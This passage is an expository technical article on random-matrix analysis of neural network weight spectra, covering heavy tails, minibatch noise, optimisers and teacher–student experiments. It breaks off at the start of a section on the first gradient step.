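# Does gradient descent without minibatch noise give weight matrices heavy-tailed spectra, and what does that mean for implicit regularisation?

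## What are weight spectra, heavy tails and gradient noise?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which mainly multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weight matrix W. These numbers start out random, and training changes them step by step to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones on a set of examples. We can see some of what training has done to a layer by computing its weight spectrum, the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW (the transpose of W times W).

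In many trained networks this spectrum has a heavy tail, meaning that the largest eigenvalues are far bigger than the typical one and that their frequency falls slowly with size, roughly as a power law. The random matrices that training starts from have no such tail. Researchers long attributed the tail to the randomness of minibatch training, in which every step uses a small random sample of the data. If that randomness were the only cause, training on the full dataset at every step would produce no heavy tail. Whether it does matters for theories of why trained networks do well on new data, and for a practical method based on those theories, which is to judge a model from its weights without test data.

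### The spectrum of a random matrix

A layer with d inputs and h outputs has a weight matrix W with h rows and d columns. W stretches some input directions more than others, and the stretch factors are its singular values. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of the singular values. A histogram of these eigenvalues is the layer's empirical spectral density.

For a purely random matrix the histogram is predictable. Suppose the entries of W are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and h is at least as large as d. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967, gives the limit of the histogram of WᵀW/d as h and d grow in a fixed ratio:

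ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ), for λ between λ₋ and λ₊

λ₋ = (√(h/d) − 1)² and λ₊ = (√(h/d) + 1)²

The density is zero outside the two edges, and the range between them is called the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The main experiments on noise-free training use h = 1500 and d = 1000, so h/d = 1.5, and its square root is about 1.225. The eigenvalues therefore lie between 0.225² ≈ 0.05 and 2.225² ≈ 4.95, with an average of 1.5.

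Papers scale WᵀW differently, which changes the range of the bulk in their plots but not its shape. Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, divides it by d, as above. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, do not divide it, so the same bulk runs from about 50 to 4,950 in their histograms. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, divide it by the number of rows, which would put the bulk between 0.03 and 3.30.

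The upper edge is sharp even for matrices of ordinary size. For layers with at least 400 columns, Martin and Mahoney estimate that chance moves the largest eigenvalue by no more than about 0.02 on their scale. An eigenvalue well beyond the edge therefore suggests that the matrix contains something other than independent random numbers.

### Spikes and tails

A spike is a single eigenvalue that lies clearly outside the bulk. It appears when training adds a strong low-rank change to W. The simplest case is a rank-one change, a column vector times a row vector, which acts along only one input direction. A weak change leaves no visible mark on the spectrum, because a spike leaves the bulk only once the change exceeds the spike threshold, which mathematicians call the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. For unit-variance noise, the threshold is a singular value of (hd)^(1/4), or about 35 for a 1500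 × 1000 matrix. The largest singular value of the random matrix is about 70, so a change about half that strong is enough to produce a spike.

A heavy tail is made up of many eigenvalues. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the standard definition, in which the density above some cut-off λ_min is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The share of tail eigenvalues above λ is (λ/λ_min)^(−(α−1)). If 500 eigenvalues lie above the cut-off, we would expect about 50 of them to be more than ten times the cut-off when α = 2, about 5 when α = 3, and none or one when α = 4.

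A spectrum with two or three spikes and an intact bulk is therefore not heavy-tailed, however far from the bulk the spikes lie. This distinction matters because a single training step can easily produce a spike.

### Measuring the tail

The usual way to get α from a list of eigenvalues is the Hill estimator. Take the k largest eigenvalues, let λ_min be the next one down, and compute

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min),

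where the sum runs over those k eigenvalues. If the logarithms average 1, α is 2; if they average one half, α is 3. Only ratios enter the formula, so the choice between WᵀW and WᵀW/d makes no difference. Clauset and colleagues derive the same formula as a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the exponent that makes the observed values most probable.

The formula needs a cut-off, and researchers choose it in two main ways. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, use the largest half of the eigenvalues, which makes λ_min the median. They wanted a steady number for ranking layers so that they could set each layer's learning rate, and the exact value mattered little to them. The other way is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov fit, which tries a series of cut-offs, fits a power law above each, and measures the largest gap between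 the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law. It keeps the cut-off with the smallest gap. Kothapalli and colleagues report both exponents and note that the Hill version is prone to bias and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version to scatter. A large isolated spike can also distort the Hill value.

A more basic problem is that one can fit a power law to any data, as Clauset and colleagues warn. The Marchenko–Pastur bulk, for example, has no tail. For h/d = 1.5 its median is about 1.16 and its upper edge is 4.95, so no eigenvalue reaches five times the median. Yet the Hill formula with the median as cut-off gives α ≈ 2.45 for this density, which could be mistaken for a sign of a heavy tail. A Hill exponent between 2 and 3 is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail until one knows what the same procedure gives for the untrained matrix.

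Clauset and colleagues also recommend comparing the fit with many synthetic samples from a true power law, and with rival distributions such as the log-normal. In their tests, they needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to locate the cut-off well. A layer with 1,000 columns has only 1,000 eigenvalues, and most of them are probably not in the tail.

Liu addresses the problem with a four-part test. The Hill exponent must lie between 1.4 and 3.0, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score must be at most 0.35. The top of the spectrum must hold no more than 85% of the mass, and the effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry the weight) must have risen since the stage when there was only a spike. The last two conditions stop one huge eigenvalue from passing as a tail. The thresholds are still a matter of judgement.

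Real networks differ from the random baseline. Liu compared 168 matrices from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, with Gaussian matrices of the same shape and overall magnitude. The trained matrix had the lower Hill exponent in 94% of cases, and the average difference was about 1.6. This comparison does not depend on a fixed threshold for a low exponent, so it is better evidence than a list of exponents, but it cannot identify the cause of the tails.

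### The "5+1" phases

The question comes from work by Martin and Mahoney, who computed the spectra of publicly available image-recognition networks and of smaller ones they trained themselves. In LeNet5, a design from 1998, they found a bulk with a few spikes. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large modern network they examined, they found a heavy tail instead. They sorted the spectra into five phases, plus a sixth that they regard as a failure.

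| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits all of it |
| Bleeding-out | A small shelf of eigenvalues sits at or just past the upper edge |
| Bulk plus spikes | One or more eigenvalues stand well clear of an intact bulk |
| Bulk-decay | Many eigenvalues lie beyond the edge, and the bulk fits the law less and less well |
| Heavy-tailed | There is no clear edge, and a power law describes the spectrum better |
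| Rank collapse (the "+1") | A large share of the eigenvalues are zero |

Martin and Mahoney explain the sequence by modelling W as a random matrix plus a "signal" added by training. In the early phases the signal is small or of low rank, and the bulk edge separates it from the noise. In the heavy-tailed phase the signal dominates and has structure at every scale, so no edge separates it from the noise. A layer with a random-like spectrum may still have learned something that is too weak to show up in the eigenvalues.

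The phases are a visual classification, and Martin and Mahoney say openly that by "theory" they do not mean theorems. They also do not claim that every network passes through all the phases in order. A further experiment drew attention to minibatch noise, because in it they moved one small network through the five main phases by changing only the batch size.

They interpret the phases as increasing amounts of implicit regularisation. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though the loss contains no penalty that favours them. Explicit regularisation is something deliberately added to the training procedure to favour some solutions, such as a penalty on large weights.

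Later research has built on that reading. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) associate α = 2 with "ideal" learning and suggest it marks a boundary between generalisation and overfitting.

Two networks can compute the same function even if only one has a heavy-tailed weight spectrum. Liu considers a network with two linear layers, A and then B, whose output depends only on the product BA. For any invertible matrix S, the layers SA and BS⁻¹ have the same product, so the predictions and loss are unchanged. But S can be chosen to give the first layer almost any spectrum, with or without a heavy tail. The argument does not carry over exactly to networks with nonlinear layers, where fewer such changes preserve the function, but it shows why a claim about implicit regularisation needs more evidence than a histogram of eigenvalues.

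### Four optimisers and three kinds of randomness

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Let G_t be the gradient at step t of the average loss over the whole training set, and let η be the step size, or learning rate.

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the step size:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η G_t

Minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has the same form, but replaces G_t with Ĝ_t, the gradient on a small random batch:

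W_{t+1} = W_t − η Ĝ_t

Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η sign(G_t)

Adam, the usual choice for large models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) G_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) G_t²

W_{t+1} = W_t − η m_t / (√v_t + ε)

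The square, square root and division apply entry by entry, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. People mostly run Adam on minibatches, but the rule also allows G_t to be computed on the whole training set, which gives full-batch Adam.

Adam's first step is equivalent to sign descent. Its averages m and v both start at zero, so after one step m is (1 − β₁)G and √v is √(1 − β₂) times the absolute value of G. Dividing m by √v cancels the size of the gradient and leaves only its sign. Kothapalli and colleagues use this to analyse that step. Their version omits the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, so with the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, every weight moves by about 3.16η.

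Step sizes are therefore not comparable between optimisers. A step size of 1 in sign descent moves each weight by 1, which is the typical size of a starting weight if the weights are initialised with unit variance. In plain gradient descent, it moves each weight by the size of its gradient, which may be a tiny fraction of 1. This is why the experiments use step sizes in the thousands for plain gradient descent and around 1 for Adam.

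Gradient noise is the difference Ĝ_t − G_t between the minibatch gradient and the full-batch gradient. It changes at every step because each step draws a new batch. Full-batch training has no gradient noise. Zhou and colleagues treat the strength of the noise as a kind of temperature, which depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (how much each step continues in the direction of earlier ones).

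Full-batch training still has two other sources of randomness. One is label noise, meaning random errors in the answers that the network is supposed to learn. These errors are part of the dataset and stay the same throughout training. The other is the random initialisation of the weights. Once the data and starting weights are fixed, full-batch training is deterministic apart from rounding. In this field's papers, "noise-free" means free of gradient noise, and the labels in those experiments are usually noisy.

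### The teacher–student model

To study spectra without gradient noise, researchers mostly use a small artificial task in which a network, the student, learns from labels that a known function, the teacher, has produced. The version of Kothapalli and colleagues is the main one here. Each input x is a vector of d = 1000 independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher looks at a single direction β in that space, a vector of length 1, and the label is

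y = log(1 + exp(β·x)) + ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian label noise with standard deviation 0.3. Everything that there is to learn about the inputs therefore lies along one line in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

The student is a network with two layers and h = 1500 hidden units:

f(x) = aᵀ tanh(Wx/√d) / √h

The entries of W and of the second-layer vector a start as independent standard Gaussians, so the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the initial spectrum of W. Training minimises the mean squared error on n examples (2,000 in the basic set-up, 8,000 in some others). It changes only W and leaves a fixed. This restriction is artificial, but it means that every change in the network's behaviour during training comes from W, the matrix whose spectrum is under study.

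A random second layer predicts poorly, so before testing, Kothapalli and colleagues draw a fresh dataset of the same size, hold W fixed, and refit the second layer, a, by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. They then measure the error on 200 new examples. The test error therefore reflects both what W has learned and an explicitly regularised second layer.

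Liu uses the same teacher and student with d = 200, 500 and 1000, always with h = 1.5d and n = 4d, and refits the second layer only in side checks. The shared design makes the two sets of results easy to compare, but it also gives them the same limitations. The main one is that the teacher has only one direction, while a real task presumably has many.

### The question

A Gaussian matrix W₀ has a Marchenko–Pastur bulk, and training turns it into a matrix W_t whose spectrum may be heavy-tailed. The change could come from the step size, the optimiser, the structure of the data, or gradient noise. Kothapalli and colleagues found that a few large full-batch steps can produce a heavy tail, so gradient noise is not always needed. Their finding leaves open which of the other three are needed, whether plain gradient descent can produce a heavy tail as Adam does, and how gradient noise affects the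 spectrum when it is present.

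## Why was minibatch noise thought to cause heavy tails, and what does it do?

Experiments and theory both suggested that minibatch noise causes heavy-tailed spectra. In experiments on small image-recognition networks, shrinking the batch turned a random-like spectrum into a heavy-tailed one. In theory, training on small random batches can give individual weights a power-law distribution even when the data do not have one. But other things changed along with the noise in the experiments, and the theory is about single weights, whereas a spectrum is a property of the whole matrix.

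### The batch-size experiments

Martin and Mahoney trained MiniAlexNet, a scaled-down version of AlexNet, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They studied two of its layers, whose weight matrices were 4096 × 384 and 384 × 192. They used SGD with momentum and a fixed step size of 0.01, tried nine batch sizes from 500 down to 2, and pooled the eigenvalues from ten runs at each batch size.

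In the larger layer, the spectrum was random-like at batch sizes of 250 and above. At 100, some eigenvalues had moved past the edge of the bulk, and at 32 clear spikes had appeared. As the batch shrank further, the spikes spread out and the bulk began to lose its shape. At a batch size of 2, the spectrum looked heavy-tailed. The smaller layer went through four of these five phases.

Test accuracy was highest at small batch sizes and fell gradually as the batch grew, a pattern already known as the large-batch generalisation gap. Martin and Mahoney suggested that both this gap and the heavy tails arise because small batches let training pick up fine-grained correlations in the data that large batches average away. If that is right, minibatch noise creates the heavy tail and also improves test accuracy.

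Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, ran a similar experiment to illustrate their random-matrix model, called high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur. They again trained a MiniAlexNet on CIFAR-10 and looked at a layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The table adds the number of steps per epoch (one pass through the 50,000 training images).

| Batch size | Step size | Steps per epoch | Spectrum after training |
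|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.002 | 50 | Random-like |
| 800 | 0.0025 | 63 | Eigenvalues bleeding out of the bulk |
| 250 | 0.008 | 200 | Bulk plus spikes |
| 100 | 0.02 | 500 | Bulk decaying into a tail |
| 50 | 0.04 | 1,000 | Heavy-tailed |
| 5 | 0.4 | 10,000 | Rank collapse |

In Martin and Mahoney's experiment, training accuracy also dropped once the batch size exceeded about 100, so the large-batch networks may have had random-like spectra partly because they had learned less. Hodgkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network to a training loss below 0.01. Their batch-1000 network still had a random-looking spectrum, even though it had fitted its training data.

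### What else changed with the batch size

A more serious problem, shown in the second column of the table, is that Hodgkinson and colleagues set the step size to 2 divided by the batch size, so the smallest batches had the largest steps. They also had the most updates, because smaller batches mean more updates per epoch.

The usual measure of gradient noise strength is the step size divided by the batch size. This ratio grows 40,000-fold as the batch size falls from 1000 to 5. But so does the step size multiplied by the number of steps per epoch, which is how far a steady gradient would move the weights in one epoch. The small-batch runs probably stopped after fewer epochs, so the real difference in movement may be smaller. Even so, we can't tell from the experiment whether the tail came from the noise or from the larger and more numerous steps. Kothapalli and colleagues found that a few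 large full-batch steps can produce a heavy tail, which makes the second explanation a serious one.

The weight decay used in these runs may be another cause of the rank collapse at batch size 5. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in proportion to the step size. The runs also used momentum of 0.9, which in its usual form makes the effective step about ten times the nominal one. With these settings, a weight that received no gradient would lose about 98% of its size in one epoch at batch size 5, about 4% at batch size 50, and 0.01% at batch size 1000. Martin and Mahoney found that an extreme penalty on large weights is enough to cause rank collapse, so the result in this row of the table may be due more to explicit regularisation than to noise.

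Martin and Mahoney's experiment is cleaner, since they kept the step size at 0.01 throughout. The number of steps still varied, from 100 per epoch at batch size 500 to 25,000 at batch size 2. To check whether the large-batch runs had been too short, they repeated the computations with ten times as much training and got substantially the same results. This is some evidence against the idea that the number of steps explains everything. A batch-500 run that lasts ten times as long has as many steps as an original batch-50 run, so if only the number of steps mattered, the two spectra should look alike. However, training ten times as long doesn't close the 250-fold difference in steps between batch sizes 500 and 2.

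They wrote that they did not aim to make strong causal claims, and they expected that changing the learning rate instead of the batch size would have had the same effect. On the generalisation gap, they pointed to later work by Shallue and colleagues, who used much more computing power and found that large batches do not in themselves make a network perform worse on new data.

A better test would fix the step size and the number of steps and change only the batch size. These experiments show that batch size affects the spectrum, but they don't show how much of the effect is due to noise.

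### Why random multiplication produces power laws

The theoretical case is easiest to see in a model with a single weight x, which predicts a label y from an input a as a·x. Take half the squared error as the loss. One SGD step is then

x → A x + B, with A = 1 − η × (average of a²) and B = η × (average of a·y),

where η is the step size and both averages run over the minibatch. With the full dataset, A and B are the same at every step. As long as A lies between −1 and 1, x settles at the minimum and stays there, so there is no distribution of x to have a tail.

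With minibatches, A and B change at every step. Most values of A shrink x, but occasionally a batch with unusually large inputs gives an A below −1, which increases the magnitude of x. A run of such batches can multiply it several times. Each further doubling requires another run, so the probability of x reaching a given distance falls by a roughly constant factor each time that distance doubles, which is how a power law behaves. Noise that is only added, like B, does not produce heavy tails unless it is itself heavy-tailed.

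The exponent follows from a short argument. Suppose that after a long time the probability that |x| exceeds a large value t is C·t^(−μ). (The papers write α for this exponent, but μ keeps it apart from the α of a spectrum.) One more step must leave the distribution unchanged. When x is large, B hardly matters, so the probability that the new value exceeds t is the average of C·(t/|A|)^(−μ), which equals C·t^(−μ) times the average of |A|^μ. The two probabilities agree only if

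E|A|^μ = 1,

where E stands for the average over batches. The mathematician Harry Kesten established this kind of result in 1973, long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

For example, if the inputs are standard Gaussian and the batch size is 1, then A = 1 − ηa². The average of a² is 1 and the average of a⁴ is 3, so the average of A² is 1 − 2η + 3η². This equals 1 when η = 2/3, so at that step size μ is 2 and the variance of x is infinite, although neither the inputs nor the labels have heavy tails. For a batch of size b, the 3 becomes 1 + 2/b, and μ is 2 when the step size is 2b/(b + 2). Setting the average of A⁴ to 1 gives the step size at which μ is 4.

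| Batch size | Step size at which μ = 4 | Step size at which μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 1.96 |

Without gradient noise, x converges for any step size below 2. At a step size of 0.67, μ is 2 with a batch size of 1, a little under 4 with a batch size of 2, and far above 4 with a batch size of 10. With a batch size of 100, the tail becomes noticeable only when the step size is almost large enough to cause divergence.

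In *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020) proved the corresponding result for linear regression with many weights, where A becomes a random matrix. They assumed that SGD uses each example only once. For Gaussian inputs, they showed that the tail gets heavier as the step size or the curvature of the loss increases, and as the batch shrinks. The weights also approach their long-run distribution exponentially fast. For other inputs, they proved only that a lower bound on the tail's heaviness changes in the same way. They argued informally that this applies to neural networks because the loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, so SGD behaves there roughly as it does in linear regression.

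At almost the same time, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, reached similar conclusions for a much wider class of methods, including SGD with momentum, Adam and a stochastic version of Newton's method. Their result is less explicit about the exponent. It requires a step to shrink distances on average but stretch them with positive probability. In their simulations, occasional large jumps helped the optimiser move from one basin of the loss to another, which is one reason to think heavy tails might be useful.

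Their analysis also includes a case in which noise produces no heavy tail. If A never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the long-run distribution has light tails as long as B does. In the one-weight example, this happens when ηa² is at most 2 for every input in the dataset. Because real datasets are finite, a small enough step size always meets this condition. Step size therefore matters as well as batch size, even in the theory that attributes heavy tails to noise.

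### Is the gradient noise itself heavy-tailed?

A separate line of work looked for heavy tails in the gradient noise rather than in the weights. According to Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, it began with a 2019 study by Şimşekli and others, which modelled the noise as alike in all directions (isotropic) and found it to be heavy-tailed. Şimşekli and others argued that such noise would make SGD prefer wide basins of the loss. Two follow-up studies supported the heavy-tail finding. Xie and others later also concluded that SGD favours flat minima, but they assumed that the noise's strength differs between directions.

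The isotropic assumption matters because pooling different weights can make the gradient noise look heavy-tailed. Suppose the noise on every weight is Gaussian, but its standard deviation is ten times as large for 1% of the weights as for the rest. About one value in 200 in the pooled data then lies more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with fewer than one in a million for a single Gaussian. A histogram over all weights could therefore look heavy-tailed even though the noise on each weight is Gaussian from batch to batch.

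Heavy-tailed gradient noise may be a result of heavy-tailed weights rather than their cause. In the recursion, the random part of A multiplies x, so the gradient noise grows with the distance of x from the minimum. If x has a heavy-tailed distribution, the noise measured during training will too. Hodgkinson and Mahoney distinguish two ways weights can become heavy-tailed. Noise that is heavy-tailed to begin with enters through B and makes the weights heavy-tailed, but random multiplication through A has the same effect even with light-tailed data. The argument that minibatch noise causes heavy-tailed weights therefore does not depend on whether that noise starts out heavy-tailed.

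### Heavy-tailed weights and heavy-tailed spectra

The argument depends on a link between heavy-tailed weights and heavy-tailed spectra. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues took the heavy-tailed spectra that Martin and Mahoney had found as a sign that the weight matrices themselves have heavy tails. Martin and Mahoney had partly encouraged this reading by comparing one layer of AlexNet with a random matrix whose independent entries followed a power law with μ = 2.5, and finding that the two spectra looked similar. But they used the random matrix as a stand-in for strongly correlated weights, and did not claim that the weights were independent draws from a power law.

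Independent heavy-tailed entries produce heavy-tailed spectra if the tails are heavy enough. An entry of size t is a rank-one change with singular value t. In a 1500 × 1000 matrix of otherwise unit-variance entries, it produces a spike only if t exceeds about 35. The matrix has 1.5 million entries, and if they follow a power law with exponent μ, the largest is roughly 1.5 million to the power 1/μ. This is about 11 for μ = 6, about 35 for μ = 4, and about 1,200 for μ = 2. Heavy-tailed entries therefore start to affect the spectrum at roughly μ = 4, and for larger μ even the largest entries are too small to produce spikes outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

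An entry of size t well above the threshold gives an eigenvalue of about t², so if the entries have tail exponent μ, the eigenvalues have exponent α = 1 + μ/2. Martin and Mahoney use this conversion for the heaviest spectra, those with α below 2, and warn that it is less precise for lighter tails in matrices of realistic size. If it held exactly, a spectrum with α between 2 and 3 would need μ between 2 and 4. Some weights in the layer would then be dozens or even hundreds of times larger than a typical one, which would be easy to see in a histogram.

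Hodgkinson and colleagues review the measurements on modern models and conclude that trained networks generally have heavy-tailed eigenvalues but not heavy-tailed individual weights. They therefore reject independent heavy-tailed entries as an explanation. They raise the same objection to the random-recursion theory, since it also predicts heavy-tailed weights.

A matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without having unusually large entries. One can build such a matrix by drawing singular values from a power law, placing them on the diagonal of a matrix of zeros, and multiplying it on both sides by random rotations. The rotations leave the singular values unchanged but make each entry a sum of many small contributions, so the entries look approximately Gaussian as long as no single singular value dominates. The heavy tail comes entirely from correlations between entries, so shuffling the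 entries at random would keep their histogram the same but produce a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney, who had developed the recursion theory, wrote that 2025 paper with a third researcher, and it still describes the step to spectra as an open question. The three suggest that free probability, which deals with sums and products of large random matrices, might allow a similar recursion on the spectrum itself. They add that the heavy-tailed weights the existing theory predicts seem to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

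Their earlier formula for linear regression suggests why this step is difficult. When the model has several outputs, the weights form a matrix, and one SGD step multiplies every row by the same random factor. That factor differs from the identity only along the few input directions present in the batch. An unlucky run of batches would therefore stretch the matrix along a few directions at a time, which seems more likely to create spikes than a long tail of eigenvalues. Nobody has proved whether many such runs could add up to a tail.

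The theory describes the distribution of the weights after SGD has run long enough at a fixed step size for that distribution to stop changing. It therefore also cannot explain the tails that Kothapalli and colleagues found after a few large full-batch steps.

### What noise does to the spectrum directly

Some more recent work models the eigenvalues or singular values directly, rather than the individual weights. So far, it explains heavy tails less well than it explains how noise widens the bulk and adds spikes.

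Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024) showed in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* that the updates of weight matrices in training can be described by Dyson Brownian motion, a model physicists have long used for random matrices. In this model, every entry of a matrix receives small independent random changes. The eigenvalues then move randomly too, but they also repel each other, more strongly the closer they are. In training, the noise level depends on the ratio of step size to batch size. In a teacher–student model and a simple generative network, Aarts and colleagues recovered two standard laws for purely random matrices, one for the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues and one for the overall histogram. The second law, Wigner's semicircle, has sharp edges and no tail.

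In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) found a less simple outcome when they trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The spectrum started as a Marchenko–Pastur bulk and ended as such a bulk plus additional structure.

Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, write down an equation for each singular value σ_k of an h × d weight matrix:

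dσ_k = [ −η u_kᵀ G v_k + ηD ( (h − d + 1)/(2σ_k) + Σ_{j≠k} σ_k/(σ_k² − σ_j²) ) ] dt + √(2ηD) dβ_k

The first term is the push from the gradient G along σ_k's singular vectors, u_k and v_k. The terms multiplied by D, the strength of the noise, push the singular values away from zero and from each other. The last term is a random walk. The equation assumes that the noise is isotropic, which Olsen and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation.

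If we ignore the gradient, isotropic noise adds an independent Gaussian matrix to the initial Gaussian one, and their sum is also Gaussian, with a larger variance. The spectrum is therefore still a Marchenko–Pastur bulk, only wider. If the noise raises the variance of the entries by 21%, for example, the upper edge of the bulk for a 1500 × 1000 matrix moves from 4.95 to 5.99. Many of the trained matrix's eigenvalues would then lie beyond the original edge, which might look like a heavy tail, but a bulk refitted to the new variance would contain them all. The spike threshold also rises, from about 35 to 38.5, so this kind of noise makes it harder for a learned signal to show up as a spike.

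For the case where the gradient does matter, Olsen and colleagues replace it with a simple restoring force and derive a long-run distribution for the singular values σ. Its density is a power of σ multiplied by exp(−cσ²), where c is a constant. The exponential dominates for large σ, so the density falls as fast as a Gaussian, although they describe the tail as a power law. The power of σ shapes only the lower part of the distribution.

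Their experiments support this. They trained a small GPT-2 language model, a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network with SGD. The spectrum they plotted matched the Marchenko–Pastur law at the start. After 200 batches, it had more mass near the edge than the law predicts, and after 400, a shoulder of large singular values lay outside the predicted range. They attribute this shoulder mostly to the gradient. In a separate run, their equation predicted the eight largest singular values of one layer well for about 300 batches, but began to fail as the tail developed. Their fitted distribution also had far too few values in the tail. They suspect that the real noise is stronger in some directions than in others. This is plausible, but it means that their theory, which assumes isotropic noise, fails for the heavy tails it would need to explain.

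Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, do allow the noise to vary between directions. They consider a trained network that minibatch noise causes to fluctuate around a nearby minimum W*. As in the work of Aarts and colleagues, the noise has a temperature T equal to the step size divided by the batch size. When T goes to zero, as in full-batch training, the fluctuations disappear and only the spectrum of W* remains. When T is large, the fluctuations along a direction in which the loss has curvature h have a variance proportional to 1/h², so flat directions, where h is small, fluctuate the most. If the number of directions with curvature near h is proportional to h^β for small h, the spectrum is a power law with α = (3 + β)/2, which gives α = 2 for β = 1.

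This is the most direct route from noise to heavy-tailed spectra in these models, but Park and colleagues call it "purely schematic", and it has at least two weak points. The first is that the variance doesn't always scale as 1/h². Solving their equation for a single direction gives a variance of TF/(2h + Th²), where F is the strength of the gradient noise in that direction. This behaves like 1/h² only when h is much larger than 2/T. In the very flattest directions, which produce the largest eigenvalues, it behaves like 1/h, so the tail is still a power law but a lighter one, with α = 2 + β. The second weak point is the assumption that the noise is about as strong in flat directions as in steep ones. If F were proportional to h, so that flat directions had little noise, the variance would stay below a fixed limit and there would be no heavy tail.

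They also find that a power-law spectrum eventually develops when the step size is too large for steady convergence. This is another reason to separate the effects of large steps from those of noise.

Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study the case where minibatch noise is strongest, with a batch size of 1 and a new example at every step. Their student network learns from a teacher that depends on only a few directions of the input. They split the first-layer weights into a part along those directions and a remainder, which carries no information about the labels. The remainder still develops spikes, even though every example pushes it in a new random direction. The push on each hidden unit also depends on the network's error, which depends on the teacher. Certain groups of hidden units therefore tend to receive related pushes at every step, and these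 accumulate into the spikes.

In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 2,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue of the remainder reached about 63, compared with an initial bulk edge of 4. The rest of the spectrum still looked like a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. In the paper's equations, the term that produces these spikes comes from the square of the single-example updates, and it would vanish if every step averaged over unlimited data. Gradient noise can therefore create large eigenvalues by itself, but here it produced a bulk with spikes rather than a heavy tail, as it did in Martin and Mahoney's larger layer even at a batch size of 16.

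These spikes also did not seem to help the network. Demir and Doğan show that the spikes can increase test error by adding variance to the network's predictions, an effect they call variance inflation. When they froze the directions of the remainder so that the spikes could not form, the test error fell below that of ordinary SGD. But freezing also stopped the remainder from growing in size, so the improvement may not be due to the missing spikes alone.

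## What does one noise-free step do to a Gaussian weight matrix?

One full-batch step of plain gradient descent adds a nearly rank-one matrix to the initial weights. If the step is large enough, the weight spectrum gains a single spike and the bulk stays where it was. Adam's first full-batch step also produces a spike, at a far smaller step size. But almost a third of Adam's update, by squared size, lies outside the spike's direction, and at the step sizes in the experiments this part is large enough to change the bulk.

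### The first gradient

Take the two-layer student f(x) = aᵀ tanh(Wx/√d)/√h, with half the mean squared error as its loss. Let w_i be the weights of hidden unit i (row i of W), and let r_k = y_k − f(x_k) be the network's error on example k. By the chain rule, gradient descent moves w_i in the direction

(a_i / (n√(hd))) · Σ_k r_k tanh′(w_i·x_k/√d) x_k,

where tanh′ is the slope of tanh.

Apart from the factor a_i, the hidden units differ only in these slopes. At initialisation w_i·x_k/√d behaves like a standard Gaussian number, so the slope has an average μ₁ of about 0.61 and a variance of about 0.10. If we replace every slope with its average, the sum becomes the same vector for all hidden units, and the whole negative gradient becomes

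−G₀ ≈ (μ₁ / (n√(hd))) · a (rᵀX),

where X is the n × d matrix of inputs. This is a column vector (a) times a row vector (rᵀX), so it has rank one.

The remainder comes from the variation in the slopes. For each hidden unit, it is a sum of n terms with roughly random signs. The terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum that differs from one unit to the next. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that the remainder has a small spectral norm (largest singular value). With high probability, it is at most a constant times log²(n)/√n times the spectral norm of the whole gradient. They assumed Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation function, and let n, d and h grow in fixed proportion.

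They also started the second layer with very small weights, so the network's initial outputs are close to zero. The errors r then nearly equal the labels y, and the gradient is proportional to a(yᵀX). Kothapalli and colleagues use larger second-layer weights. Their student's initial outputs have a variance of about 0.39, against a mean square of about 1.01 for the labels, so r and y differ noticeably. The gradient is still close to rank one, but its row vector contains an extra term from the network's random initial output.

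### What the step learns about the teacher

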